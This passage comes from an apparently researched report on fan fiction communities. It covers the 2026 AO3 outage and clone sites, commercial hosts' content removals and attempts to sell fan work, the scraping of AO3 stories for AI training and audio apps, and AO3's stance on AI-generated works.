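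The outage also made the rule about asking permission harder to follow. Many readers know an author only through her AO3 page, where they can leave a comment or check whether she has given blanket permission. With those pages unavailable, even a conscientious reader might have had no way to ask. Authors could not turn on the archive lock during the outage either, and one writer told followers on Bluesky that stories she had locked beforehand were on ao3.life anyway.

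The most serious threat came from writers who said they would delete all their work once the site returned. Minkel reports that several were saying this by the time the first anger had passed. In early 2024, some *Harry Potter* fan fiction writers did remove their work from the internet after strangers sold bound copies of popular stories from that fandom. So a reader who copied a story to save it could have helped push the author to take it down for everyone else.

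AO3 came back on November 15 without user icons or the tool for importing works from other sites, and it offered downloads in only one format. Another outage followed that Thursday. By November 20 people were posting and commenting again.

### How to read the quarrel

Some of the evidence suggests that the norms collapsed. Within days, large numbers of people copied or read stories without asking, whereas podfic makers took years to work out their customs. A reader who saw a folder of thousands of stories also learned that many others were ignoring the rule. That matters on Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm partly because they expect others to.

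But the people who ran the copies mostly accepted that authors had a claim. ao3.life and Archive Salvation both offered to remove stories on request, and ao3.life's creator apologized when he closed the site. They had replaced "ask first" with "tell us if you mind", which is roughly the rule that one podfic group used in 2007. This version is weaker, since it makes the author find the copy and complain, and somebody who has stopped writing may never notice. Still, a person who thought authors had no say wouldn't have offered a removal address at all. (Copyright law may also have prompted the offers.)

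Minkel thinks the outage exposed a long-standing rift between the stories people missed and the authors who wrote them, but didn't cause it. Part of the quarrel fits that description. Readers who message an author to demand her stories are treating her as a supplier, and Avery thought authors were the most outspoken "because it's our work".

Most writers are also readers, though, and neither group was united. One writer urged people to download, some posted their own files, and Avery accepted private sharing. According to Carpenter, some readers objected to the drives too. The sharper disagreement was about scale. Sending a friend a story resembles the way fans lent each other fanzines, and the sender can pass on the author's wishes, but a public folder reaches people who have never heard of the author.

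This suggests that fans were still defending the norm and could enforce it against anyone visible. They can shame a website's owner or send its host a takedown notice. Neither is much use against folders passed around on Discord, because the author may not know they exist. The anonymity that lets a closeted fan read safely also protects someone who copies friends' stories.

Minkel's own survey gives some idea of what writers felt. She put out an open form for fans, and fan fiction writers in particular, because she wanted to hear from people away from the social media sites that spread the most inflammatory posts furthest. She closed it after 100 people had replied, with answers totaling 42,000 words, or about 420 words each. The replies are better evidence of why writers felt as they did than of how common those feelings were. People who were indifferent to the drives were unlikely to fill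 in the form, and it was aimed mainly at writers, not at readers who had used the drives happily.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people complied. That would require counting the readers who copied stories, those who looked at a shared folder and decided against it, and those who were content to wait. An unknown number of the 126,592 people who visited ao3.life were authors checking for their own work, and the 2,000 requests could represent many more stories or far fewer authors. AO3 could still compare how many works users deleted after November 15 with how many they delete in an ordinary month, which would at least show how many writers carried out their threat.

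## What happens when hosts and businesses try to profit from fandom?

Readers who copied stories during AO3's outage mostly wanted to read them, but companies have tried to profit from fan work. Some host it and earn money from advertising or subscriptions. These hosts have to satisfy advertisers, app stores and card companies, and they have deleted work that broke none of fandom's own rules. Other companies have tried to sell the stories, which means persuading fans to give up their rule against selling.

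### Removals on commercial sites

In September 2002 FanFiction.Net announced that it would stop accepting stories rated NC-17, the label US cinemas use for films closed to children. A month later it deleted the ones it had, without giving writers a vote. The site had received many complaints about certain adult stories, and a third of its 118,000 or so registered users said they were 18 or younger. Until then, the site had used a pop-up to ask readers whether they were over 17. Some writers took their stories to Adult-FanFiction.org, an archive that opened in response, and others went to LiveJournal.

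LiveJournal was no safer. On May 29, 2007, it suspended about 500 journals and groups after activists calling themselves Warriors for Innocence, who searched the web for pedophiles, complained to the company and reportedly to its advertisers. Staff chose accounts largely by the "interests" listed on their profiles, such as incest or rape. A fan writer might list such a word because she wrote about it, and an abuse survivor because it had happened to her. The suspensions therefore hit survivors' groups and a Spanish-language discussion of *Lolita* along with *Harry Potter* fan fiction.

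Fans named the episode Strikethrough because LiveJournal crosses out the names of suspended accounts. The company had suspended the accounts without warning, and fans protested so loudly that the chief executive apologized within days and the company restored many of them. That August LiveJournal suspended two artists over explicit *Harry Potter* drawings. Some fans moved to smaller sites that ran on the same software or, from 2009, to Dreamwidth, which former LiveJournal employees had founded. Many others stayed for years because their friends were there.

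Tumblr came under pressure from Apple, which removed its app from the App Store in November 2018 after child sexual abuse images got past the site's filters. On December 3, Tumblr, then owned by the phone company Verizon, announced that it would ban pictures and videos of sex and most nudity two weeks later. It still allowed written erotica. Tumblr used software to choose which images to hide, and FIRE reports that the software disproportionately flagged art by Black creators while missing actual pornography.

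Fan artists moved to Twitter and to small sites such as Pillowfort. Visits to Tumblr fell by roughly 30 percent within a few months. Verizon sold the site in 2019, reportedly for less than $3 million, although its value had been falling long before the ban. The new owner allowed nudity again in 2022 but still banned images of sex acts.

Wattpad rewrote its rules on explicit content in August 2026. Characters in sexual scenes must be at least 18, stories may not glorify coercion, and sex has to support the story without being its main purpose. Wattpad had already announced the age limit for April 2024 in *Upgrading our moderation capabilities*, citing the differing standards of its readers around the world. Wattpad says its position on explicit work hasn't changed, and the people who called the update a total ban on smut were wrong. But the new wording appears to forbid porn without plot,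 a long-established genre of fan fiction.

It is less clear who pushed for the change at Wattpad than at Tumblr. Parrish (2026), in *Readers Are Freaking Out Thinking Wattpad's Updated Explicit Content Policy*, suspects the companies that process card payments. Wattpad sells subscriptions and works with publishers and television producers. Payment companies had already pushed the game stores Steam and itch.io to restrict legal adult games, and they have also pressured AI image sites. This is an inference from Wattpad's business, and no one has shown that a card company asked for anything.

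The new rule is also vague. In *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal*, Keisha D (2026) doubts that anyone can measure whether a story exists mainly to arouse. The piece appeared on the site of the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, which campaigns against restrictions on fiction. Keisha D predicts that writers will censor themselves and that moderators will flag queer stories first. Tumblr's record makes the second prediction plausible, but Wattpad's rules are too recent to have produced any evidence.

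Keisha D also describes writers moving their stories to AO3 overnight but gives no count. AO3's totals don't show an obvious surge. It gained about a million accounts between June and late October, but it had also gained a million between early 2026 and June.

Some AO3 users feared that the newcomers would bring Wattpad's standards and try to get explicit stories removed by reporting them. AO3 answered that it had no plans to change what it accepts. According to a second article by Parrish, *Archive Of Our Own Isn't Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus* (2026), it added that the number of reports against a story doesn't affect its decision.

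None of these four hosts seems to have consulted writers before acting. Patreon, where fans pay creators monthly, shows that a commercial host can consult the people its rules affect. *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026) describes how Patreon published draft rules on adult work, harassment and teenagers' safety in December 2025, took comments by livestream, Discord and email, and issued the final version in March. Patreon still made the decision, and it depends on card companies more directly than Wattpad does, but its creators could object before the rules took effect.

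Fans handled explicit work by labeling it and letting readers choose. Labels help readers who want to avoid something. But hosts had to satisfy app stores and activist groups, and labels did little to address their objection, which was that the site carried the material at all.

### Who is allowed to sell a story

In the spring of 2007, a start-up called FanLib opened a site meant to do for fan fiction what YouTube had done for video. Its founders came from outside fandom. The company had raised about $3 million from investors and had already run official writing contests for television shows such as *The L Word*. Writers could win prizes and attention, and the company would make money from advertisers and studios.

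Fans objected at once, pointing out that FanLib's terms left each writer to face any copyright claim alone while the company would keep the revenue. Fiesler cites their hostility as one reason the site failed, and notes that they objected even though copyright owners might have approved. FanLib closed in 2008.

Fans seem to have minded outsiders profiting from what they gave each other for free more than they feared lawsuits. If they had only feared lawsuits, a site on good terms with the studios should have pleased them.

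In May 2013, Amazon announced Kindle Worlds, which offered to pay fan fiction writers for stories based on a few licensed properties, including *Gossip Girl* and *The Vampire Diaries*. Writers received 35 percent of net sales for works of at least 10,000 words and 20 percent for those of 5,000 to 10,000. A writer earned about $1.05 a copy on a long story priced at $2.99. An author who published an original novel through Amazon at the same price could keep roughly twice as much.

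Amazon also took the rights to each story for as long as its copyright lasted, and the owner of the show could reuse a writer's new characters without paying her again. The rules banned pornography and crossovers, which combine characters from different sources. Fans complained about the terms but didn't revolt as they had against FanLib, and most kept writing elsewhere. Amazon closed the service in August 2018.

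The closure of Kindle Worlds is weak evidence about whether fans will accept payment, because the program excluded many of the kinds of story that fans most like to write, and its catalog left out nearly all of the largest fandoms. For example, someone who wrote explicit stories about Draco Malfoy couldn't have sold them there.

The next two cases come from the same fandom. *Manacled*, by SenLinYu, pairs Draco with Hermione Granger and was the second most-read work on AO3 at the end of 2024. Hobbyists had long bound copies by hand for themselves and their friends. Then, as Minkel recounts, strangers began selling copies on Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts. Many advertised hand binding but sold cheap print-on-demand books at a markup. SenLinYu tried to stop them, but new sellers kept appearing. Angry fans also accused hobby binders who had never charged anyone.

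The usual sanctions failed because the sellers had no reputation among fans to lose, and their customers wanted the book more than they cared about its author's wishes. An author can send a takedown notice, but needs another for each new listing. In early 2024 SenLinYu announced that *Manacled* would be taken down and a rewritten version published as a novel. The novel, *Alchemised*, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller.

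Fans call it "pull to publish" when an author removes a story from the internet, changes whatever belongs to somebody else, and sells the result. Minkel remembers earlier writers doing this secretly, with arguments when other fans found out, and was struck by how openly SenLinYu announced it. *The Love Hypothesis*, Ali Hazelwood's 2021 romance, began as *Star Wars* fan fiction. At least two other novels by writers of Draco and Hermione stories came out in the same year as *Alchemised*.

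| Case | Who decided to sell | Who was paid | How fans reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanLib | A start-up | The start-up | Protest; the site closed in about a year |
| Kindle Worlds | The writer, on Amazon's terms | Amazon, the show's owner and the writer | Some criticism, little interest |
| Bound copies on Etsy | A stranger | The stranger | Anger; some authors deleted their work |
| Rewritten novels | The author | The author and her publisher | Widespread criticism at first, now much more acceptance |

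Fans have relaxed the rule against selling most when the fan writer herself decides to sell and gets paid. When someone else sells her work, they are as hostile as they were in 2007. The law could explain part of this, because a rewritten novel contains only what its author may lawfully sell, whereas a bound copy of *Manacled* contains J. K. Rowling's characters. But fans also revolted against FanLib, which had sought the studios' support, so who profits seems to matter apart from the law.

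We don't know how many fans have changed their minds about selling fan fiction. Fiesler's interviews recorded the older attitude: some fans resented E. L. James for selling *Fifty Shades of Grey*, a story she had first given away. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group the same questions since. Sales of *Alchemised* don't show whether fans approve, because many buyers have never read fan fiction. Fans who disapprove may also stay quiet when their friends are celebrating a book deal.

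### Owning the servers

Naomi Novik published her call for "An Archive of One's Own" on May 17, 2007, in response to FanLib. She wanted an archive without advertisements that fans would run and pay for themselves. Twelve days later, the LiveJournal suspensions known as Strikethrough showed fans who had no interest in FanLib why they might need one. Fiesler describes the resulting archive as a way to avoid both dependence on unfriendly hosts and exploitation by companies like FanLib.

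AO3's non-profit status removes most of the pressures that acted on the other hosts. It has no advertisers who could withdraw and no official app that Apple could remove from its store. The OTW has no shareholders who could sell the archive, as Verizon sold Tumblr. It still uses outside payment companies to collect donations. If one cut it off, the donations would stop, but the stories would stay up while the OTW spent its reserves.

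Non-profit status also helps with the law. In November 2025 the Organization for Transformative Works told worried users that the internet laws then under discussion did not affect AO3. Regulators were concerned with features such as endless scrolling and recommendations, which AO3 doesn't have and commercial sites use to keep people online.

The OTW bans commercial promotion on the archive to keep it non-commercial. The volunteers who enforce the ban explained it in a 2025 post. A writer may not link to a shop, a tip jar or a paid subscription, for herself or for a friend. She may not write "Thanks for the coffee!", because that hints at a donation. The ban covers usernames, comments and wholly original fiction as well as fan fiction. A character in a story may have a Patreon account, as long as it doesn't lead readers to a real one. Breaking the ban carries the same penalties as copying.

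AO3's rule is stricter than fans' own custom. Many fans approve of auctioning a promised story for charity, but an author breaks the rule if she notes on AO3 that hers was "a $100 bid for Fandom Trumps Hate", a charity auction. She may name the event but not mention the money. One advantage of such a broad ban is that volunteers only have to look for references to money, not judge whether a cause is worthy or a price is fair.

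The ban doesn't prevent "pull to publish," in which an author takes down her fan fiction and publishes it as a novel, since she can delete her work whenever she likes. She can't advertise the novel on AO3, but she can link to her Tumblr, even if she sometimes promotes the book there.

### What independence costs

The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) spends little for an organization that runs a site of AO3's size. It planned to spend about $1.2 million on all its projects in 2026, or roughly ten cents for each AO3 account. It expected $830,450 in income and planned to take up to $375,000 from its reserves, mostly because of heavy spending on servers that year. Its legal advocacy costs under $3,000 because the lawyers volunteer.

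Donors have usually given more than the OTW asks for. The April drive beat its target by about $212,000, which covers over half of the planned withdrawal. The October 2025 drive raised $288,692 from 8,753 people. But even in April, when more people gave, there was fewer than one donor for every thousand accounts, so AO3 depends on a tiny minority who pay for everyone else's reading.

The OTW has more trouble finding volunteers than money. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its volunteer numbers grew by about 5 percent, while AO3 grew from nine million accounts to eleven million. According to the OTW's 2026 newsletters, the Policy & Abuse backlog shrank in February for the first time since 2024. In May, tag wranglers handled more than 650,000 tags, around 1,400 each. Much of the complaints work doesn't involve fans breaking rules, and about a quarter of the complaints in 2025 concerned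 spam comments.

Development is also slow. AO3 left its "open beta" test phase only in April 2026, more than 16 years after it opened, and the OTW said the change was mostly cosmetic. A commercial site of this size would have a paid engineering team. Such a team might not have prevented the security incident in October, since well-funded companies get hacked too, but it might have repaired the damage in less than two weeks.

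AO3's success has also left fandom with fewer places to go. When LiveJournal suspended accounts in 2007, fan fiction was spread over many sites, and no single owner could take most of it offline. In October 2026, one incident took all of AO3 offline, and the OTW had to reach its users through a commercial host. An early message about the shutdown appeared on AO3's Tumblr page (Brown, 2026, *A fan fiction site got hacked. Its users are panicking*).

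### Does a norm last only as long as its host allows?

The removals suggest that a fan community's norms depend on who owns its site. Writers on all four commercial sites had customs for handling explicit work, but a company could override them in a day or a month. AO3's ban on selling also depends on fans owning the servers. If the OTW started taking advertising, it would have a reason to ask which stories advertisers disliked.

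Fans' customs mostly survived when hosts removed stories. Writers that FanFiction.Net turned away in 2002 kept labeling explicit stories elsewhere, and their successors built the practice into AO3's posting form. This fits Fiesler's view that fans' long shared history lets their norms outlast a change of site. FanFiction.Net still has about 852,000 *Harry Potter* stories, so a host can forbid what many writers want and keep many other writers.

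FanLib had complete control of its own site but could not make fans accept its idea of fan fiction, because they had no need to go there. A host's power over a norm depends on how hard it is for fans to leave. LiveJournal had much more of this power than a start-up like FanLib because people's friends were there.

Pull to publish, in which writers take down a fan story and sell a rewritten version, suggests that a norm can weaken even when fans own the host. Owning AO3's servers has let fans keep advertisements out of the archive, and its written rule on money has stayed strict. But many fans outside the archive have come to accept selling rewritten stories.

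So the saying is too strong. A host decides what people can publish and find on its own site, but fans can keep a norm after a host turns against it if they have another place to go and enough of them move together. Both conditions held in 2002 and 2007. They are harder to meet now because so many stories are in one archive and no other fan-run site is ready to take in millions of people.

The outage was a small test of this. Some writers tried SquidgeWorld, a much smaller archive, and on November 3 its operators were still behind on requests for help. Squidge.org's *Support Questions* (2026) replied publicly to one person whose email address had stopped working and who had asked whether the site was like AO3 or would be "censoring works based on personal morals".

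## Can fans refuse to let AI companies and app makers use their work?

Fans who dislike a host's rules can sometimes move their stories elsewhere, but moving doesn't protect the stories from outsiders who copy them to train a language model or fill an app. The custom of asking permission doesn't help either, since someone who collects millions of texts may never have heard of it.

### How AO3's stories got into language models

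A language model learns to write from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. One large source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that uses software to copy web pages and offers the copies to anyone for free. The software copied AO3's public stories too. In 2023 Gizmodo published an essay by a fan writer who had only recently realized that their stories had helped train chatbots.

Fans noticed the effects in Sudowrite, a paid writing assistant that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. It could write in the Omegaverse, a genre that *Supernatural* fans invented around 2010, whose characters are alphas, betas or omegas. The genre has its own vocabulary and mating habits loosely borrowed from wolves. *Fans and AI* (Black and Jacobs, 2025) reports that Sudowrite's ability to write in the genre surprised both its creator and its users. According to *AO3 vs AI*, a commentary from the University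 of British Columbia's law school, people concluded that the model had learned from sites like AO3 because the genre's vocabulary would rarely appear outside fandom.

That clue pointed to fan fiction but not to a particular site, since Wattpad also has Omegaverse stories. The OTW provided better evidence when it confirmed that Common Crawl contained AO3's data.

### A request and a speed limit

*AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, a May 2023 statement by the Organization for Transformative Works, reports that AO3 added code in December 2022 asking Common Crawl not to copy the site again. It also says that AO3 limits how fast any visitor can load pages, with no exemption for researchers, and that volunteers watch the traffic for signs of mass copying.

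Websites usually use a small text file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may not collect. A crawler should read the file before it starts, but the file can't stop one that ignores it. An organization that runs a crawler under its own name has a reason to obey, because site owners would otherwise complain and block it. That reason doesn't apply to someone using rented servers and a pseudonym. The practice is also breaking down on a larger scale, according to the librarian Kate Dohe (2025), who writes in *Have You Proved You're Human Today?* that the bots that harvest text for AI violate many of the established rules of web crawling.

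AO3 could have tried to block all automated copying, but the OTW thought this would be difficult or impossible without also blocking legitimate visitors. Google's search engine and the Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages, collect text in much the same way as AI companies. The OTW also could not get stories removed from existing datasets.

The OTW's lawyers also told the US Copyright Office that writers should be able to opt out of having their work used to train AI. That September, AO3 (2023) encouraged fans to send the Office their own views on whether companies should need permission in advance. Many fans wanted an opt-in rule, under which a company could use a story only if its author had agreed. Commenters on the May statement pointed out that an opt-out rule puts all the work on writers, and that writers who have died can't opt out. Fans who ask permission before writing a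 sequel to another fan's story already follow an opt-in rule, so the OTW asked the government for a weaker rule than many fans follow among themselves.

### Two audio apps

In May 2024 the makers of an app called Lore.fm promoted it on TikTok as "Audible for AO3". Users would paste in a link to a story and within minutes hear a synthetic voice read it. According to Fanlore's *Lore.fm*, some fans were glad to have an easier way to listen to stories, while others objected that writers would have to opt out. The makers released the app to people with invitation codes on May 16 and announced the next day that they were withdrawing it because of the backlash. The criticism worked, probably because the people complaining were the customers the app needed.

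WordStream, a bigger operation, sold subscriptions to audiobooks with synthetic voices. Its owner was Cliff Weitzman, chief executive of the text-to-speech company Speechify. On December 22, 2024, the writer Easter Kingston found one of her stories on the site. Black and Jacobs put the number of stories taken from AO3 in the hundreds, and Fanlore's *Theft of Fanfiction Perpetrated by Cliff Weitzman, WordStream, Speechify* puts it in the thousands. Software had also made covers for the stories, and many of the covers showed a man and a woman when the story was about two men or two women.

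Weitzman replied that he was dyslexic, that he planned to let listeners tip the authors, and that he would remove the work of anyone who emailed him a valid claim. Fans spread the story on social media, wrote to him and complained to the companies that kept his site online. The site went down and came back several hours later without its fan fiction section. The fans who wrote Fanlore's account don't know whether the complaints, the extra traffic or Weitzman himself took it offline. Minkel reports that Weitzman had probably hidden the stories rather than deleted them, since people could still reach them through other parts of the app.

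### Twelve million stories on Hugging Face

In early April 2025, according to *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, a user called nyuuzyou copied 12.6 million AO3 works and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. AO3 numbers its works in order. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, they went through the numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and kept the full text of every public work, with its author's username and tags. At one page per second this would take two years, so the copying must have run faster or started long before. In *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, nyuuzyou called this their most expensive dataset so far, so AO3's speed limits may at least have made the copying expensive.

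PaperDemon, an art and writing site that nyuuzyou had also copied, warned about the copying on April 15. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, nyuuzyou took material from seven platforms, and by April 23 every dataset had been deleted or disabled after takedown notices. nyuuzyou responded with a counter-notice, a formal objection that lets a US host restore material unless the person who complained goes to court. Hugging Face's page for the AO3 dataset still shows a message that access is disabled.

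nyuuzyou had meanwhile uploaded the collection to ModelScope, a Chinese site, and to a personal website in Russia. ModelScope removed it within hours. The Russian copy stayed up, since a US takedown notice has no force there. Some fans suggested reporting the foreign hosts to the Chinese and Russian governments for carrying gay and sexual stories. That would have meant asking two governments that block AO3 to censor its writers' work again.

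Removal also came too late for copies people had already saved. Hugging Face's page lists 2,244 downloads in a month, although one person can account for several. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, by trentmkelly, shows another limit of takedown notices. It contains identifying details for about 13 million works, but not the stories themselves, and lists training generative AI among its purposes. A writer can hardly claim that it reproduces her story, but anyone with the list could use it to find the stories that are public.

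### One day of ao3.life

One person built ao3.life, the clone site that appeared during AO3's outage. In *An apology from Ganesh*, Ganesh describes himself as a 17-year-old from India who had seen fans sharing folders of saved stories and wanted to make the stories searchable. He used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on 40 virtual machines to search the internet for shared folders and old datasets. The agents compiled more than 70,000 links. Some led to unfinished drafts, and Parrish (2026), in *A Scam Website Is Trying To Cash In On AO3 Outage*, reports that users also recognized stories they had deleted or made private.

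The site charged for AI-narrated audiobooks after the first three minutes and promised authors 91 percent of the profits. Ganesh says he sold about 11 audiobooks. Authors who wanted their work removed had to prove who they were by leaving a note on their AO3 profile, which, as Cole points out, they couldn't do while AO3 was down. Other users suspected that the site was collecting email addresses to learn who was behind the pseudonyms, which Ganesh denies.

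The OTW told people who reported ao3.life that it was taking action, but that "the legal system is much slower than online life". Ganesh closed the site before the legal system acted. He understood that each legal demand covered only particular works, but he took the demands as a sign that he was doing something wrong. He was also swayed by a survey on the site, in which 3,184 people said it had made them happy and 3,057 said it had made them unhappy. Only about one in twenty of the site's 126,592 visitors answered.

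| Case | What fans used | What the operator had to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore.fm, May 2024 | Criticism | Its intended customers | The makers withdrew it after a day |
| WordStream, December 2024 | Criticism, emails, complaints to web hosts | A professional reputation | The stories vanished from view within hours |
| Hugging Face dataset, April 2025 | Takedown notices | Little, behind a pseudonym | The host disabled it, but a copy stayed up in Russia |
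| ao3.life, November 2026 | Criticism and over 2,000 removal requests | The approval of fans he wanted to help | The creator closed it after a day |

Shame worked on people who wanted something from fans or had a reputation to protect. It had no visible effect on nyuuzyou, and in that case the outcome depended on whether each host would act. All four cases involved somebody fans could see. A company that downloads Common Crawl and trains a model on it doesn't publish the stories, so writers have no page to report and may never learn that it used their work.

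### What the archive lock can and can't do

The OTW advised worried writers to use the archive lock. Fanlore's *Restricted Work* explains that a locked story doesn't appear when someone searches AO3 without logging in. The lock therefore stops ordinary crawlers, which have no account. The OTW promised only "some protection", since a person with an account could still run copying software.

The lock also can't stop logged-in readers from downloading a story and sharing the copy. This is probably how locked stories reached ao3.life, whose main sources included folders of readers' saved copies. Other stories may have been public when somebody copied them and locked only later.

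Writers seem to have locked their work in waves, after the Sudowrite discovery, after WordStream and again after the Hugging Face upload. By October 2023 about 966,000 of AO3's 11.7 million works were locked, or one in twelve. The 2025 dataset contained 12.6 million public works when AO3 held about 15 million, so perhaps as many as one in six were locked. The real share was probably lower, because writers posted some of the missing works after the copying ended. Comparing these figures with AO3's March 2021 data release, which recorded whether each work was locked, could show how much the AI scare changed.

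Locking a story shuts out readers who don't have an account. Anyone who wants an account has to request an invitation and wait. After the outage, the Organization for Transformative Works (2026) didn't reopen the invitation queue until two days after the site returned. People who are afraid to keep a fandom account on a shared computer can't read locked stories at all. Locking hurts newer writers most, because they depend on strangers finding their work.

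In 2023, some fans also held a writing marathon called "Knot in My Name", hoping to corrupt AI systems with a flood of Omegaverse stories. But publishing more of these stories seems more likely to teach a model the genre than to corrupt it.

### Fans as copyright claimants

Fans, who for decades had worried about letters from copyright owners' lawyers, were now sending takedown notices themselves. They are entitled to do so because a fan writer owns the copyright in what she adds to the original, such as new characters and her own wording. But few go further than a notice. Many fans lack the knowledge, money or inclination to pursue a claim, according to Betsy Rosenblatt, the OTW's legal chair, cited in UBC's commentary. Privacy is another obstacle, since a takedown notice must include contact details, which the host may pass on.

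One of the dataset's defenders on Hugging Face argued that the OTW had no right to demand its removal, because AO3 doesn't own the stories it hosts. He accepted that individual writers could send notices, though he thought the dataset was fair use. If he is right about ownership, removing all 12.6 million stories would take notices from a great many writers.

During the WordStream dispute, some fans proposed telling Warner Bros. and other studios, expecting their lawyers to defeat Weitzman. Other fans were horrified. They argued that a studio might decide the fan fiction was the real problem, and that everyone would be safer the less often courts considered fan fiction. A commenter on the OTW's statement argued that stricter copyright law could harm fan writers, since they also make new works from other people's without permission. UBC's commentary takes up this point.

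How serious that risk is depends on what fans claim. A fan writer can safely object to a site posting her whole story, because her own story doesn't reprint the novel it borrows from. AO3 already requires permission for audio readings, so fans who objected to Lore.fm and WordStream were asking outsiders to follow a rule they already follow themselves. It is riskier for her to claim that no one may learn from her story without permission. If a court accepted that claim in broad terms, J. K. Rowling's lawyers could use it against fan fiction.

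### The case for letting models read fan fiction

The legal argument for training on fan fiction without permission rests on fair use, the same doctrine that protects fan writers. US law on this is unsettled, and judges in early cases have reached different conclusions on different facts. UBC's commentary suggests that copying stories to train a model is probably reproduction, but that a writer would struggle to show how much of her story a company had used. It also cites a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which may make fair use harder to claim when the new work competes with the original. Fan writers don't sell their stories, so they might find it hard to show that a chatbot hurts them in the market.

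In an interview that the OTW excerpted in May 2023, Rosenblatt was also enthusiastic about the benefits of AI systems reading fan fiction, Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reports. A commenter who defended her argued that a model trained only on books old enough to be out of copyright would learn the attitudes of the 1920s, while fan fiction offers newer and more varied ideas about who people can be. Another commenter doubted that training on fan fiction would help, because models trained on billions of words still assumed that a firefighter was a man, and such faults tended to disappear only after somebody corrected them directly.

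Many fans were furious, and some wanted Rosenblatt to resign. Part of the anger came from fans taking her legal judgment as a moral one. She could believe that training is lawful and still support a right to opt out, as the OTW's lawyers did.

People who build AI models as a hobby offered a different defense. One Hugging Face user wrote that attacking the AO3 dataset hurt people working downstream of the large companies, which had never been open about their own data. This is a fair description of who gets punished, since fans could remove nyuuzyou's public dataset but not a company's private copy. However, it doesn't answer the objection of the writers, who never agreed to either copy.

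### Researchers who asked

Academics have also copied AO3 in bulk. The violence-warning studies used nearly all its public works up to August 2021, and the researchers didn't contact millions of authors. Fans' opinions of this depend on the details. For *Ethical and privacy considerations for research using online fandom data*, Dym and Fiesler (2020) interviewed 25 fans and then surveyed 4,117 people who read or wrote fan fiction, recruiting them through Tumblr and Twitter.

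Respondents were more comfortable with academic research than with journalism, and with studies that count things than with studies that quote people. They mainly feared exposure. Fewer than 10 percent used their real name in fandom, and about a third worried that people in their offline lives would find out what they read or wrote. Only 5.9 percent said that somebody had violated their privacy in fandom. Still, 90 percent wanted credit when other fans reused their work, and 60 percent wanted it when researchers did. But about a third chose "it depends", often because they wanted to know whether an article would mock them.

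Dym and Fiesler recommend that researchers ask fans for permission to quote them whenever reasonably possible. When asking is impossible or the risk is very low, they suggest leaving out names, collecting only the data the study needs, and paraphrasing posts so that nobody can trace them.

The survey is a poor guide to fans' views on AI because it predates current chatbots and its list of possible worries didn't include companies. Fewer than 5 percent of respondents wrote in a concern of their own, but the most common of these was how private companies might use their data.

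For *FICSIM*, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed the custom of asking writers before using their work. They were testing whether software can judge how alike two long stories are in plot, tone or theme. It mostly couldn't, and its judgments depended more on who had written the stories. They needed fiction that was unlikely to be in the software's training data, so they chose AO3 stories begun and finished after the December 2022 request to Common Crawl. Although they believed that AO3's policy allowed academic data collection, they wrote to each author, explained the project and offered a way to withdraw at any time. They also promised not to train models on the stories, and they require the dataset's users to promise the same. The dataset contains 90 stories from 46 fandoms.

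Nyuuzyou's upload of 12.6 million works appeared the same year and probably included many of the stories that Johnson and colleagues had carefully asked for. Their method could not have produced a collection that large, because sending 12.6 million requests at one a minute, day and night, would take 24 years.

Even at a small scale, asking fan authors for their stories went badly for one group of AI researchers. An AO3 support volunteer had told them that leaving comments on stories was a suitable way to contact authors. AO3 later suspended their account for spam because they had sent everyone the same introduction, as their university's ethics rules required. Their appeal failed, and when the suspension ended they decided not to collect any more stories, to avoid worsening relations between fans and AI researchers. They advise others against using the same procedure.

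Authors could add a line about research and AI training to their blanket statements, so that researchers who want permission would not have to ask for it in the comments. Scrapers could still ignore the line, just as crawlers can ignore a text file.

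## What rules have fans made for work generated with AI?

Fans have had little success in keeping their stories out of AI training data. They have more say over how their communities handle AI-generated stories that other fans post. Their rules for these stories are only a few years old and range from acceptance with an optional label to an outright ban.

### AO3 accepts AI works

In a May 2023 statement on AI, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) said AO3 allows works made wholly or partly with AI tools, as long as they otherwise count as fanworks. The OTW reasoned that AO3 exists to preserve all fanworks, not just the best ones, and that works fans generate with AI are also "within our mandate to preserve". It added that someone who posts a large number of AI works in a short time may be breaking the rules against spam.

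The statement came during the dispute over Rosenblatt's interview about AI systems reading fan fiction. Futurism reports that the OTW deleted its excerpt of the interview and apologized, but some writers then threatened to remove their stories because AO3 would accept AI works. One Twitter user said they would rather see AO3 gain 100,000 unreadable human stories a day than a single AI one.

Many people who commented under the statement argued that a computer can't be a fan, so what it generates isn't a fanwork. This argument isn't decisive, because a person who loves the characters may still have chosen the plot, typed the request and decided to post the result. Others wanted AO3 to treat AI stories as plagiarism, but its volunteers judge plagiarism complaints by comparing two texts, and a generated story usually has no single original to compare it with.

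One commenter copied out a petition that asked AO3 only to add a line against AI works to its terms of service. It also suggested a box for authors to tick confirming that a human wrote the story. The petitioners didn't want AO3 to scan stories for AI, or to let users report suspected cases, because they expected people to use such reports to harass writers. They accepted that some AI stories would get in anyway, and were willing to leave those to the poster's conscience. Another commenter argued that a ban, like a law against littering, would be worth having even without harsh enforcement.

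A line like that might have influenced fans who care what other fans expect of them. But an opponent of a ban pointed out that people who ignored it would post AI stories without labels, so readers could no longer filter them out.

AO3's position seems to have stayed the same since, even when it revised its terms of service in 2024. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* reports that in 2025 the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) had no plans for a ban. Its secretary, Qiao Chu, said that nobody can be certain a work is AI-generated unless the author discloses it. In the spring of 2026, Dawn Felagund and Grundy noted in *Fandom Draws the Line* that AO3 still allowed AI works but didn't mention this in its terms or FAQ. They suspect that its leaders don't want to advertise the fact when they have to raise money from fans.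 The OTW said in 2023 that decisions by the US Copyright Office could affect its approach, and it has promised to seek public comment on any change to the terms.

### The voluntary tag

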